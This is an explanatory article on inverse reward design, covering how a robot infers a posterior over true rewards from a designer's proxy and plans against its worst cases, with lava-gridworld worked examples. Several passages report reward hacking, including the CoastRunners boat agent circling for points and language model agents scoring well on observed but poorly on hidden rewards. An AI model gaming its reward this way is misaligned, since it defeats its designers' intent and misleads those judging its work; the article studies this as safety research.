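# Risk-Averse Planning over a Reward Posterior in Inverse Reward Design

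## The problem: a reward function applied where its designer never looked

Inverse reward design is a method in artificial intelligence for inferring what a designer wants from the reward function the designer wrote. A reward function is a formula that scores behaviour, and an agent (a robot or a program) chooses its actions to make the score high. Designers write the formula with particular situations in mind, and it can produce bad behaviour in situations they didn't consider. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that an agent treat the written formula as evidence of what the designer wants. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the formulas the designer might have meant, and plans cautiously where those formulas give different scores.

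Inverse Reward Design gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot, Rob, to reach a target. She expects Rob to meet mostly grass lawns and dirt paths on the way, so she trains a perception system to recognise these terrains. She then writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. But Rob comes to lava. The perception system was never trained on lava, so its classification is meaningless and the reward computed from it is arbitrary. Rob may then drive into the lava even though its planning works as intended, because the reward gives lava a value that Alice never chose.

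Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give two less dramatic cases. A self-driving car detects an unfamiliar object on the road, and a robot vacuum reaches a floor pattern it has never encountered. The car should slow down or change lanes because a mistake could be catastrophic, while a mistake by the vacuum would do much less harm.

### Decision processes, features and weights

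Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A gridworld is a map of square cells that researchers use as a simple test. Rob's state in a gridworld is the cell it stands on, and its actions are moves north, south, east and west. The rule might be that a move succeeds 95 times in 100 and otherwise leaves Rob where it was.

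A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "go east from this cell, north from that one". A trajectory is the sequence of states visited in a single run, such as the seven cells Rob crosses between its start and the target. A trajectory's return is the total reward along it.

Features are measured properties of a state. Rob could have four of them, one each for dirt, grass, lava and target, with the value 1 if the cell is of that kind and 0 if it is not. Adding up each feature along a trajectory gives the feature counts: a route over six dirt cells to the target has a dirt count of 6 and a target count of 1. A weight is the number that fixes how much one unit of a feature adds to the reward or takes from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work with linear rewards, for which

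return(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is its list of feature counts and w is the list of weights. When chance affects the outcome, using expected feature counts in the same formula gives a policy's expected return.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice sets a weight of +10 on the target, −1 on each dirt cell and −3 on each grass cell. She doesn't think of lava, so its weight is 0. A reward function that matched what she wants would put −50 on each lava cell.

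| Route | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Target | Return as Alice wrote it | Return as Alice wants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour over dirt | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Short cut over grass | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Short cut over lava | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8 | −92 |

Rob takes the detour on a map with only dirt and grass, as Alice hoped. When lava replaces the grass, the short cut has the highest return, so Rob takes it.

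Linearity limits the method less than it may seem to because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a feature can itself be a complicated function of the state. The choice of features still matters a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the features were the red, green and blue values of the terrain's colour, probably no set of weights would represent the designer's wishes well.

### Proxy reward and true reward

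The proxy reward is the reward function Alice wrote. The true reward is the one that captures what she wants, and Rob has no access to it. The training environment is the one she had in mind when she wrote the proxy, here a map of dirt and grass, and the deployment environment is wherever Rob acts later. In the table, the proxy and the true reward agree on every route in the training environment, so Alice could not find her mistake by testing Rob there.

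*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes two ways in which a wrong reward function does harm. One is a negative side effect, which occurs when the designer rewards one task and leaves out other things that matter. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over. Rob's trip through the lava is also a negative side effect.

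Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and did not finish the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

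The boat race fits inverse reward design less well than the lava does. OpenAI chose the score for that course, so the proxy failed in its own training environment, whereas the method assumes a proxy that works reasonably well there. Inverse reward design deals with a narrower form of hacking, in which two features are correlated in the training environment but not later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a similar example. A cleaning robot's success might ordinarily correlate with how much bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain.

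Alice can improve her reward by adding a penalty for lava once she has thought of it, and the owner of the box-moving robot can do the same for vases, but Amodei and colleagues argue that a large environment holds too many kinds of "vase" for anyone to list, from electrical sockets to the walls of the room. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes a similar argument using the example of a self-driving car, concluding that in many domains nobody can make the specified reward match the true one perfectly.

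The problem persists in more capable agents. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same mismatch between proxy and intention in current language models, with the added difficulty that these models can reason about how people evaluate them. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small test environments from 2017 into text and had language models act in them. Some of these environments track both an observed reward and a hidden one that reflects what the designer intended. In an environment with a short but hazardous route, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. When the researchers trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap widened.

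Part of the failure, though, came from their prompts, which left out the goal of each task. In a boat-race environment, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. This closed about half of the gap to a reasoning version of the model, which scored 48.42 without the instruction.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

*Inverse Reward Design*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, builds on *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009). The earlier paper separates the reward that drives an agent from the standard by which an outsider judges it. Singh and colleagues called this standard the fitness function, since they had evolution in mind, and looked for the reward function that leads to the highest fitness.

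One of their experiments placed an agent in a gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every time step the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. All the functions that outperformed the best fitness-only reward penalised thirst. So a reward that differs from the designer's goal can serve that goal better than a direct copy of it.

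Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took what they call the reward design problem from this work. A designer has a true reward in mind, a model of the environment, a set of reward functions to choose from, and an expectation of how the agent will behave under each. The designer must pick the proxy that leads to behaviour with a high true reward. Singh and colleagues hold that the best proxy may differ from the goal because the agent has limits, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the difference to the limits of the designer, who can overlook things.

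In inverse reward design, the agent works backwards from the proxy and the training environment to infer which true rewards could have led a fallible designer to write that proxy. Inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour, whereas here the evidence is the proxy itself. The inference needs a designer model, which is an assumed probability that a designer with a given true reward would write a given proxy.

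### Belief about the reward, and chance in the world

The inference is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, the probability of each candidate before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given candidate is true. Multiplying each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the products to sum to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the evidence.

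Suppose there are two candidates for Alice's true reward, one in which grass is bad and one in which it is good, each with a prior of 0.5. Alice would write her grass-avoiding proxy with probability 0.9 if she dislikes grass, and with probability 0.1, by mistake, if she likes it. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.45 and 0.05, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.9 and 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this operation as zeroing and rescaling, which means setting the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence (here, those in which Alice writes something else) to zero and scaling up the rest by a common factor.

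For lava, suppose the candidate true weights are −50, 0 and +50, each with a prior probability of one third. The training environment contains no lava, so all three weights lead to the same behaviour there. Alice's proxy is therefore equally likely under each, and the posterior is the same as the prior. Rob has learned a good deal about grass but nothing about lava, and the method is designed to use this difference.

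It also means that Rob's beliefs about lava come entirely from the prior, and Bayesians disagree about what a prior should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. For cases like this, Amodei and colleagues suggested a lopsided prior, under which random changes to the environment are more likely to be bad than good because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking.

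Uncertainty about the reward is different from randomness in how the world responds. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, uses the standard terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric". Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the events themselves, so data cannot remove it. If Alice tells Rob that lava is bad, Rob's uncertainty about the reward shrinks, but its wheels will slip as often as before. A planner can average over the wheel slips and still be cautious about the reward. Inverse reward design concerns this caution about epistemic uncertainty.

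### Two ways to make an agent cautious

One approach is to infer a posterior over reward functions and then plan for its worst cases. The planning step matters because uncertainty about the reward doesn't make an agent cautious unless the planner uses it. With the three candidate weights for lava, the short cut has a return of −92, 8 or 108, while the detour has a return of 4 in every case. The short cut's average return is 8, so an agent that maximises the average still drives across the lava, while an agent that maximises the worst-case return takes the detour because 4 is better than −92.

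*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same effect with a computed posterior, in a gridworld with one tile of unknown reward. Under the posterior mean, crossing the tile had a value of 8.0 and going round had 5.2, so the agent crossed. When the agent instead maximised the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the agent went round.

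The other way keeps a single reward function and subtracts a penalty term from it:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a)

where s is the state, a is the action and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Amodei and colleagues listed both approaches among possible remedies for side effects in 2016, a year before inverse reward design appeared, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) also discusses them side by side. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a penalty on changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. It would tend to keep Rob out of the lava, since a destroyed robot can pursue no goals at all. A penalty on changes to the terrain would not, because lava is still lava after Rob has driven into it.

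Inverse reward design needs a record of the training environment, a model of the designer, and features that can express the true reward under some set of weights. Turner and colleagues' method needs none of these and assumes nothing about how the designer went wrong, but it does need a value for λ, which roughly represents how mistaken the designer thinks the written reward might be.

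## Inferring the true reward from the proxy

In their designer model, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better the robot behaves under it in the training environment, as measured by the true reward. This assumption applies only to the training environment, and the proxy may be badly wrong elsewhere. If two candidate rewards give the same return to everything Rob could do in the training environment, the proxy is equally strong evidence for both, even if one of them is the formula Alice wrote.

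### The designer model

An inverse reward design problem consists of a set of candidate true rewards, the training environment, the set of proxies the designer could have written, a model of how the robot behaves under each proxy, and the proxy she wrote.

Let w̃ be the weights of Alice's proxy and w the weights of a candidate true reward. Let φ̄(w̃) be the feature counts that Rob can expect to collect in the training environment when it acts on w̃. If w is the true reward, this behaviour is worth w · φ̄(w̃). The designer model is then

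P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̄(w̃)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σᵥ exp(β w · φ̄(v))

The sum runs over every proxy v that Alice could have written, and becomes an integral if the weights can take any value. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. It is always positive, so every proxy has some probability, and it grows with x, so proxies with better results are more probable.

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing proxies. She picks one at random when β = 0 and becomes almost certain to pick one of the best as β grows. At β = 1, a proxy whose behaviour is worth one unit less than another's is about 2.7 times less likely to be picked. Doubling every candidate's weights has the same effect as doubling β, so β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards.

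Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also need a model of the robot. They assume that Alice expects each trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(w̃ · φ(ξ)). She therefore expects Rob to usually take a good route but sometimes a worse one. This maximum entropy distribution comes from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning.

Bayes' rule turns the designer model into the reward posterior:

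P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̄(w̃)) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, and the symbol ∝ ("proportional to") leaves out the final rescaling.

### An example with two routes

Suppose the training map offers Rob two routes to the target. Route A crosses six dirt cells, and route B crosses two dirt cells and two grass cells. Each dirt cell is worth −1. Rob does not know whether a grass cell is worth −1 or −3, or whether a lava cell is worth −20, −5, 0, 5 or 10. Before seeing Alice's proxy, he considers all ten combinations equally likely. For simplicity, suppose also that half of the possible proxies lead to route A and half to route B, and that Rob always follows the route he chooses. Alice's proxy leads to route A.

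| Grass weight | Return of A | Return of B | Probability that Alice's proxy leads to A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| −3 | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The fourth column comes from the designer model with β = 1. The value for a grass weight of −1 is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.12, and for −3 it is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88. The priors are equal and the two values sum to 1, so they are also the posterior. Rob concludes that Alice probably dislikes grass, because a designer who minded grass no more than dirt would have wanted the shorter route and would have written a proxy that leads to A only if she had made a mistake.

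How firmly Rob concludes this depends on β:

| β | Posterior for grass −1 | Posterior for grass −3 | Posterior for each lava weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Neither route touches lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect either return. The last column therefore never changes: each of the five lava weights keeps its prior probability of one fifth, however skilled Rob assumes Alice is.

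The lava weight in Alice's own proxy has no effect either, because Rob would have taken route A in training whether she had written 0, −7 or 1,000. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) points out that the inference depends only on the behaviour that the proxies produce. The candidates therefore need not have the same form as the proxies. Alice can write a simple linear formula while Rob considers more complicated ones, provided he can work out what each candidate implies about the behaviour.

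### Why the normalising constant matters

Z(w) is called a normalising constant because dividing by it makes the probabilities of all possible proxies sum to 1. It is the same for every proxy but differs between candidate true rewards, so Rob cannot leave it out. In the example, route A has a return of −6 under both grass weights. Without Z(w), both weights would get the same score, e⁻⁶, and Rob would learn nothing about grass. The evidence about grass comes from comparing route A with route B, which enters the formula only through Z(w).

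Leaving out the constant Z(w) can also distort the inference. Suppose Rob is unsure whether the target is worth 10 or 20, and both routes reach it once. Without Z(w), the second candidate would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the first, only because it gives every route a higher reward. With Z(w), the extra ten units multiply both the numerator and the denominator by e¹⁰ and cancel. The two candidates remain equally probable, as they should, because a choice between two routes to the target gives no information about the target's value.

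Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version of this. If someone adds the same list of numbers φ₀ to the feature counts of every trajectory, the numerator and every term of Z(w) gain the same factor, exp(β w · φ₀), so the posterior doesn't change. A sensor that always counted two extra grass cells would therefore not change the inference. Rob can learn from the proxy how routes compare with each other, but not how good any of them is in absolute terms.

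*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) examines the same difficulty in robots that learn from demonstrations and corrections. In its example, a robot arm that ignores the normaliser can learn the wrong reward and knock a box off a table. A poor approximation of the normaliser can also lead to a wrong inference.

A second constant, easily confused with Z(w), rescales the posterior so that the candidates' probabilities sum to 1. One peer reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confused the two and suspected a fundamental error in the method, but withdrew the concern after the authors clarified the text. The second constant sums over true rewards and is easy to compute, whereas Z(w) sums over proxies, and each term requires working out how a robot with that proxy would behave. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable because it has one hard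 sum inside another.

### Two approximations

Alice could have written any of infinitely many proxies, so Rob has to estimate Z(w). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two methods, Sample-Z and MaxEnt-Z.

Sample-Z replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample w₁, …, w_N. Rob plans a route in the training environment for each sampled proxy and records its feature counts. It also plans for the candidate w itself, as though Alice had written the true reward, and adds the result to the sum:

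Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · φ̄(w)) + Σᵢ exp(β w · φ̄(wᵢ))

In the conference proceedings, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print this formula without β in the first term. Their preprint has β in both terms, as does Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which develops the method further. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, because each term should measure a proxy on the same scale. The two versions agree when β = 1.

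The researchers added the first term because it worked better in practice. In the thesis, Hadfield-Menell suggests this is because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no achievable behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour planned for w. In the two-route example, suppose Rob samples three proxies and all three happen to lead to route A. Without the first term, the estimate is 3e⁻⁶ for both grass weights, so Rob learns nothing. With it, the estimate for a grass weight of −1 gains a term of e⁻⁴, because the best route for that weight is B. The posterior becomes 0.28 for that weight and 0.72 for the other, much closer to the exact values of 0.12 and 0.88.

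Rob can store the feature counts of the sampled proxies and reuse them for every candidate, so each new candidate requires solving only one more planning problem.

MaxEnt-Z compares the behaviour with other trajectories, and avoids the sum over proxies altogether:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̄(w̃)) / (Σ_ξ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β

This is the formula for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Rob works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's proxy, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. The better Rob thinks Alice is at designing rewards, the larger β is. At β = 2, Rob reasons as though Alice had led it along route A twice.

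In the example, MaxEnt-Z gives exactly 0.12 and 0.88, because there is one route for each kind of proxy. The two methods give different results when more proxies lead to one route than to the other. If three out of four possible proxies lead to route A, the posterior probability of a grass weight of −3 falls to 0.77 under the original designer model, because a careless designer would probably have chosen a proxy that leads to route A anyway. MaxEnt-Z still gives 0.88, because it counts each route once, however many proxies lead to it. It can therefore be overconfident when most of the proxies available to the designer produce the same behaviour.

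### Sensors that agree only in training

The same reasoning covers the form of reward hacking in which two features occur together during training but not later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by giving Rob two sensors, each of which indicates whether a cell is dirt, grass or target, for a total of six features. The sensors always agree on the training map.

Suppose a target cell is worth 10 and a grass cell −3, and Alice's proxy takes both values from the first sensor. Rob can consider a candidate reward that relies on the first sensor, one that relies on the second, and one that gives each sensor half the weight. All three give every route on the training map the same return, so if they were equally probable before Rob saw the proxy, they are equally probable afterward.

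Now let Rob meet lava, which registers as target on the first sensor and as grass on the second.

| Candidate | Value of a real target cell | Value of a lava cell |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the first sensor | 10 | 10 |
| Gives each sensor half the weight | 10 | 3.5 |
| Relies on the second sensor | 10 | −3 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally treats the lava as a target and drives to it if it is closer than the real target. Under his posterior, Rob is certain about the real target's reward but uncertain about the lava's, even though nobody told him that the first sensor might be misleading. This requires the candidate rewards to include some that use the second sensor. If Rob's designers had discarded that sensor's readings as redundant, he would not have been uncertain about the lava.

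### Demonstrations and instructions

Although MaxEnt-Z turns the proxy into imaginary demonstrations, one reason for Alice to write a proxy instead of demonstrating route A is that demonstrating can be hard. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, which nobody can steer by controlling its motors directly. People usually demonstrate a movement to such an arm by specifying a series of points and letting a program move the arm between them.

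A clumsy demonstration also makes the inference harder, because the movement may not be optimal under any of the candidate rewards. A robot that infers a reward and then optimises it would never carry out such a movement. Behaviour planned from a proxy is at least optimal under some reward.

The two methods also make different assumptions about the person. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that inverse reinforcement learning treats people as though they did not know that the robot was watching. It assumes that someone who makes coffee does so for the coffee. Applied naively, the method could produce a robot that tries to drink coffee itself. A designer, by contrast, writes a proxy to influence the robot, and the designer model assumes that she chooses it for the behaviour it will cause.

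A proxy resembles an instruction in this respect. Linguists use the term "pragmatics" for how listeners work out what a speaker means from the words the speaker chose and avoided. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example "some of the apples are red". The sentence is literally true if all the apples are red, but most listeners take it to mean that some are not, since a speaker who meant "all" would normally have said so.

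Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose it is equally likely at first that only some apples are red or that all of them are, and a speaker always says "some" in the first case but only one time in ten in the second. On hearing "some", the listener should believe with probability 1 / 1.1 = 0.91 that not all are red. This inference depends on what else the speaker could have said, and in inverse reward design Z(w) accounts for the other proxies Alice could have written.

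Models of pragmatics commonly include a literal listener who takes words at face value, a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a more sophisticated listener who reasons about the speaker's choice. A robot that optimises the proxy directly is like the literal listener, Alice is the speaker, and Rob is the listener who reasons about her choice. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that an employee who does not know what situation the boss had in mind will have trouble interpreting the boss's instructions.

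### What one proxy cannot reveal

Lava was missing from Alice's map, but a feature can remain uncertain even when it is present in the training environment. In an example from Mindermann and colleagues, Alice has an agent that buys plane tickets. She wants a cheap flight but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). The best flight in the training environment costs $7 and has no stops.

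Alice starts with a weight of −1 on each dollar, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a weight of −5 on each stop. The agent now picks the $7 flight, and Alice considers the job done. She has forgotten about red-eyes, because the agent never wrongly picked one after she fixed the layovers. On its next task, the agent buys a cheap red-eye when she would have preferred to pay more.

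The agent would not learn from inverse reward design what Alice thinks of red-eyes. Her proxy is evidence that the $7 flight is the best on offer. That is consistent with her true red-eye penalty of $3, but also with no penalty, because the layover alone makes the $6 flight as bad as one costing $11. As Mindermann and colleagues remark, a person who knew only that Alice dislikes layovers would have the same difficulty.

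A good proxy identifies the best behaviour in the training environment but gives little information about how the other behaviours rank. Mindermann and colleagues quantify this limit for a designer who never makes mistakes. If she chooses one proxy out of ten, the agent can learn from at most ten possible outcomes, whereas a full ranking of the ten has 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800. They therefore have the agent ask Alice to choose from small sets of proxies, including some that lead to second-rate flights.

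The flight example shows both a weakness and a strength of the original method. The agent doesn't learn how Alice feels about red-eyes, which she could easily have told it. But its posterior reflects that uncertainty, whereas her proxy gives red-eyes a weight of exactly zero.

### The prior on unseen features

Critics can fairly object that the posterior for lava is just the prior. One conference reviewer asked what to do about the prior, but accepted that no answer would be universal. The two-route example shows how much the prior matters. The five lava weights average −2, so lava looks slightly bad. If Rob's designers had left −20 off the list, the average would have been +2.5 and lava would have looked good. No proxy written for the training map could correct either impression.

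Hadfield-Menell largely conceded the point to Filan. The experiments used a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior, which treats good and bad surprises as equally likely. Hadfield-Menell attributed this choice to laziness. A better prior would allow for rare catastrophes. Filan pointed out that making extreme values more likely in both directions would not be enough, because the good extremes would balance the bad ones. The prior would have to be lopsided, as Amodei and colleagues had suggested.

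Lava keeps its prior in the example only because the chosen prior treats grass and lava as unrelated. Suppose instead that Rob's designers believed that people who dislike grass also dislike lava, and allowed only two combinations: grass at −3 with lava at −20, and grass at −1 with lava at 10. Seeing the proxy would then raise the probability that lava is worth −20 from 0.5 to 0.88, even though Alice had never considered lava. Such a link could be useful if it were correct, but it would have to come from knowledge about people in general.

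The objection is right, and any claim that lava is probably dangerous needs a separate justification. But the posterior distinguishes Rob's ignorance about lava from its evidence about grass, whereas the proxy doesn't show that the −3 for grass was deliberate and the 0 for lava was accidental.

### Systematic mistakes

The designer model allows for mistakes but conveniently assumes that serious ones are rarer than minor ones and that each is independent of the last. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the model is simple and that real designers may err in a consistent direction.

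Suppose Alice misreads the training map and thinks route A has three dirt cells instead of six. She then believes A is worth −3, and prefers it even if she minds grass no more than dirt. Rob would assign a posterior probability of 0.58 to a grass weight of −3 if he knew about the misreading, but he does not, so he assigns 0.88.

More evidence makes this worse. Hadfield-Menell's thesis extends the method to several training environments, each with its own proxy, by multiplying the likelihoods together:

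P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(w̃_N | w, M_N)

where M₁ to M_N are the environments. The multiplication is valid if the designer's mistakes in different environments are unrelated. If Alice misreads five similar maps in the same way, Rob's posterior for −3 climbs to 0.99995, whereas a robot that allowed for the misreading would stop at 0.82.

The thesis reports that the method works with proxies written by people. Thirty participants used sliders to set reward weights for five gridworld maps, either with a separate proxy for each map or with one proxy for all five. The researchers measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible plan, on 100 new maps. Participants who wrote separate proxies, which the inference combined into one posterior, finished sooner and produced lower regret. They also found the process easier, rating it 5.49 compared with 2.35 on a seven-point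 scale. Applying the inference to the single proxy also lowered its regret, but it remained higher than with separate proxies. A second study, in which 60 people designed rewards for a simulated robot arm near a table, a vase and a person, gave similar results.

These studies show that the simple designer model can be good enough to be useful, but they only weakly test it against systematic mistakes. The researchers showed participants the trajectory to aim for, so nobody could be wrong about the goal, and most slips in setting the slider would not have ruined Rob's estimate of grass.

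### Knowing the training environment

The calculation also requires Rob to know what the training environment contained. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that "training environment" can be understood in two ways. Literally, it is whatever environment the developers used while they adjusted the reward until the system behaved well. They can keep a record of it, much as they know which dataset they used to train an image classifier. It can also mean the designer's mental picture of where the robot will work. Rob would then have to infer that picture too, and the method doesn't include a way to do that.

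An error in the record can be serious. Suppose Rob wrongly believes that the training map offered a choice between route A and a short cut over two dirt cells and two lava cells. Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of 0, so under the proxy Rob would have taken the short cut. Rob would assume that Alice had seen this and approved, when in fact she had overlooked lava. With β = 1 and the same five lava weights, the probability that lava is harmless or good would rise from 0.6 to more than 0.999. Omitting something that Alice did test is a milder error, because it only leaves Rob uncertain about a matter she had settled.

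Keeping an accurate record seems feasible for a physical robot or a simulator with a fixed set of test maps. It is harder when the designer relies on imagination, or never noticed that a map had lava in a corner no sensible route would enter.

The model also ignores why Alice chose her training map. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that developers do not pick their test environments at random, and often choose them to bring out what they think is important. A robot could learn something from that choice, and Alice could take advantage of a robot that does. Once she realises that Rob will meet lava, she can add some to the map and check that her proxy still leads to a route she likes.

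## Planning against the worst case

The posterior gives Rob a probability for each candidate reward, but he still has to choose a single route. The obvious rule is to take the route with the highest expected return, weighting each candidate by its probability. Under this rule, the spread of the posterior doesn't affect his choice.

### Why averaging ignores the spread

Suppose the posterior assigns probability pᵢ to the candidate weights wᵢ. The expected return of a trajectory ξ is then

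Σᵢ pᵢ (wᵢ · φ(ξ)) = (Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ) · φ(ξ) = w̄ · φ(ξ)

where w̄ is the list of mean weights. The feature counts φ(ξ) are the same under every candidate, so they come out of the sum. Rob therefore ranks the routes exactly as he would if he were certain that w̄ was the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected the rule for this reason, since it throws away the uncertainty that the inference was meant to find.

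Suppose Alice now deploys Rob on a map with lava. The target is worth 20 and each dirt cell −1. A short route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour crosses ten dirt cells. The lava weight is equally likely to be −20, −5, 0, 5 or 10, as it was before Rob saw the proxy.

| Lava weight | −20 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of short route | −4 | 11 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 14 | −4 |
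| Return of detour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The short route has the higher average return, so a robot that maximises expected return drives across the lava. It would do the same if lava were certain to be worth −2, the average of the five weights, or equally likely to be worth −1,002 or 998.

Such a robot can still avoid lava if its prior is pessimistic enough. It goes around the lava whenever the mean lava weight is below −6, and replacing −20 with −50 in the list would lower the mean to −8. The robot would then avoid lava because it expects lava to be bad, since uncertainty alone never makes it go around.

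The result also holds for nonlinear rewards. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, adapt an older proof from inverse reinforcement learning to show that it holds for any distribution over reward functions as long as returns are bounded. However, the candidates must have the same transition probabilities, which describe how the world responds to actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that an average over several reward functions reduces to one ordinary planning problem with the averaged reward. If the transition probabilities also differ, finding the best policy for an equal mix of just two candidates is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

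Planning with the mean can also lead to behaviour that the evidence seems to contradict. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes a finding by Choi and Kim that the best policy for the posterior mean reward may be inconsistent with the demonstrations from which the reward was inferred. The same can happen with a proxy. In the earlier example with routes A and B, suppose Rob's prior had given a grass weight of −1 a probability of 0.95. After seeing Alice's proxy, he would still give it 0.72, and the mean grass weight would be −1.56. Route B would then be worth −5.12 and route A −6, so Rob would take route B even though Alice's proxy leads to route A on the same map. This is the right choice if Alice makes as many mistakes as β = 1 implies, but it would surprise a designer who had tested her proxy on that map.

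### The lowest return of a whole trajectory

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of weights {wᵢ} from the posterior and look for the trajectory whose lowest return over the sample is highest:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_{w ∈ {wᵢ}} w · φ(ξ)

The planner scores each trajectory by its lowest return under any of the sampled rewards, then picks the trajectory with the highest score (the "argmax"). This score is called the trajectory-wide minimum. On the deployment map, the short route scores −4 and the detour scores 10, so Rob takes the detour.

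Rob gives up 4 units of expected return by doing this. For any lava value from −5 to 10, the short route would have returned 1 to 16 units more. The minimum does not measure how often the short route is better or by how much.

Worst-case planning uses the candidates' probabilities only through the sampling. A weight of −20 counts in full if it is in the sample, whether its posterior probability is 0.2 or 0.001, and not at all otherwise. If its probability is 0.2, the chance of missing it in five random draws is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The worst lava weight in the sample would then be no lower than −5, so the short route would be worth at least 11 and Rob would cross. With 20 draws, the chance of missing the −20 falls to about 1 percent. The number of samples therefore partly determines how cautious the robot is, though the formula doesn't show this.

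Another weakness appears when two plans have the same lowest return. Suppose a third route crosses six dirt cells and a patch of ice, and the ice is worth −4, 0 or 12. Its lowest return is 10, the same as the detour's, so the formula ranks the two equally even though the third route could return 14 or 26. Grand-Clément proves that a plan that is optimal in the worst case may be no better than another plan under any candidate and worse under at least one. He also shows that choosing the tied plan with the highest total return over all candidates removes the problem.

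### A new minimum at every step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a version that takes the minimum separately for each state s_t along the trajectory and adds up the results:

ξ* = argmax_ξ Σ_{s_t ∈ ξ} min_{w ∈ {wᵢ}} w · φ(s_t)

This per-step minimum gives the same answer on the deployment map, where lava is the only uncertain terrain and the same candidate is worst for every lava cell. The two versions can disagree when different candidates are worst for different terrains.

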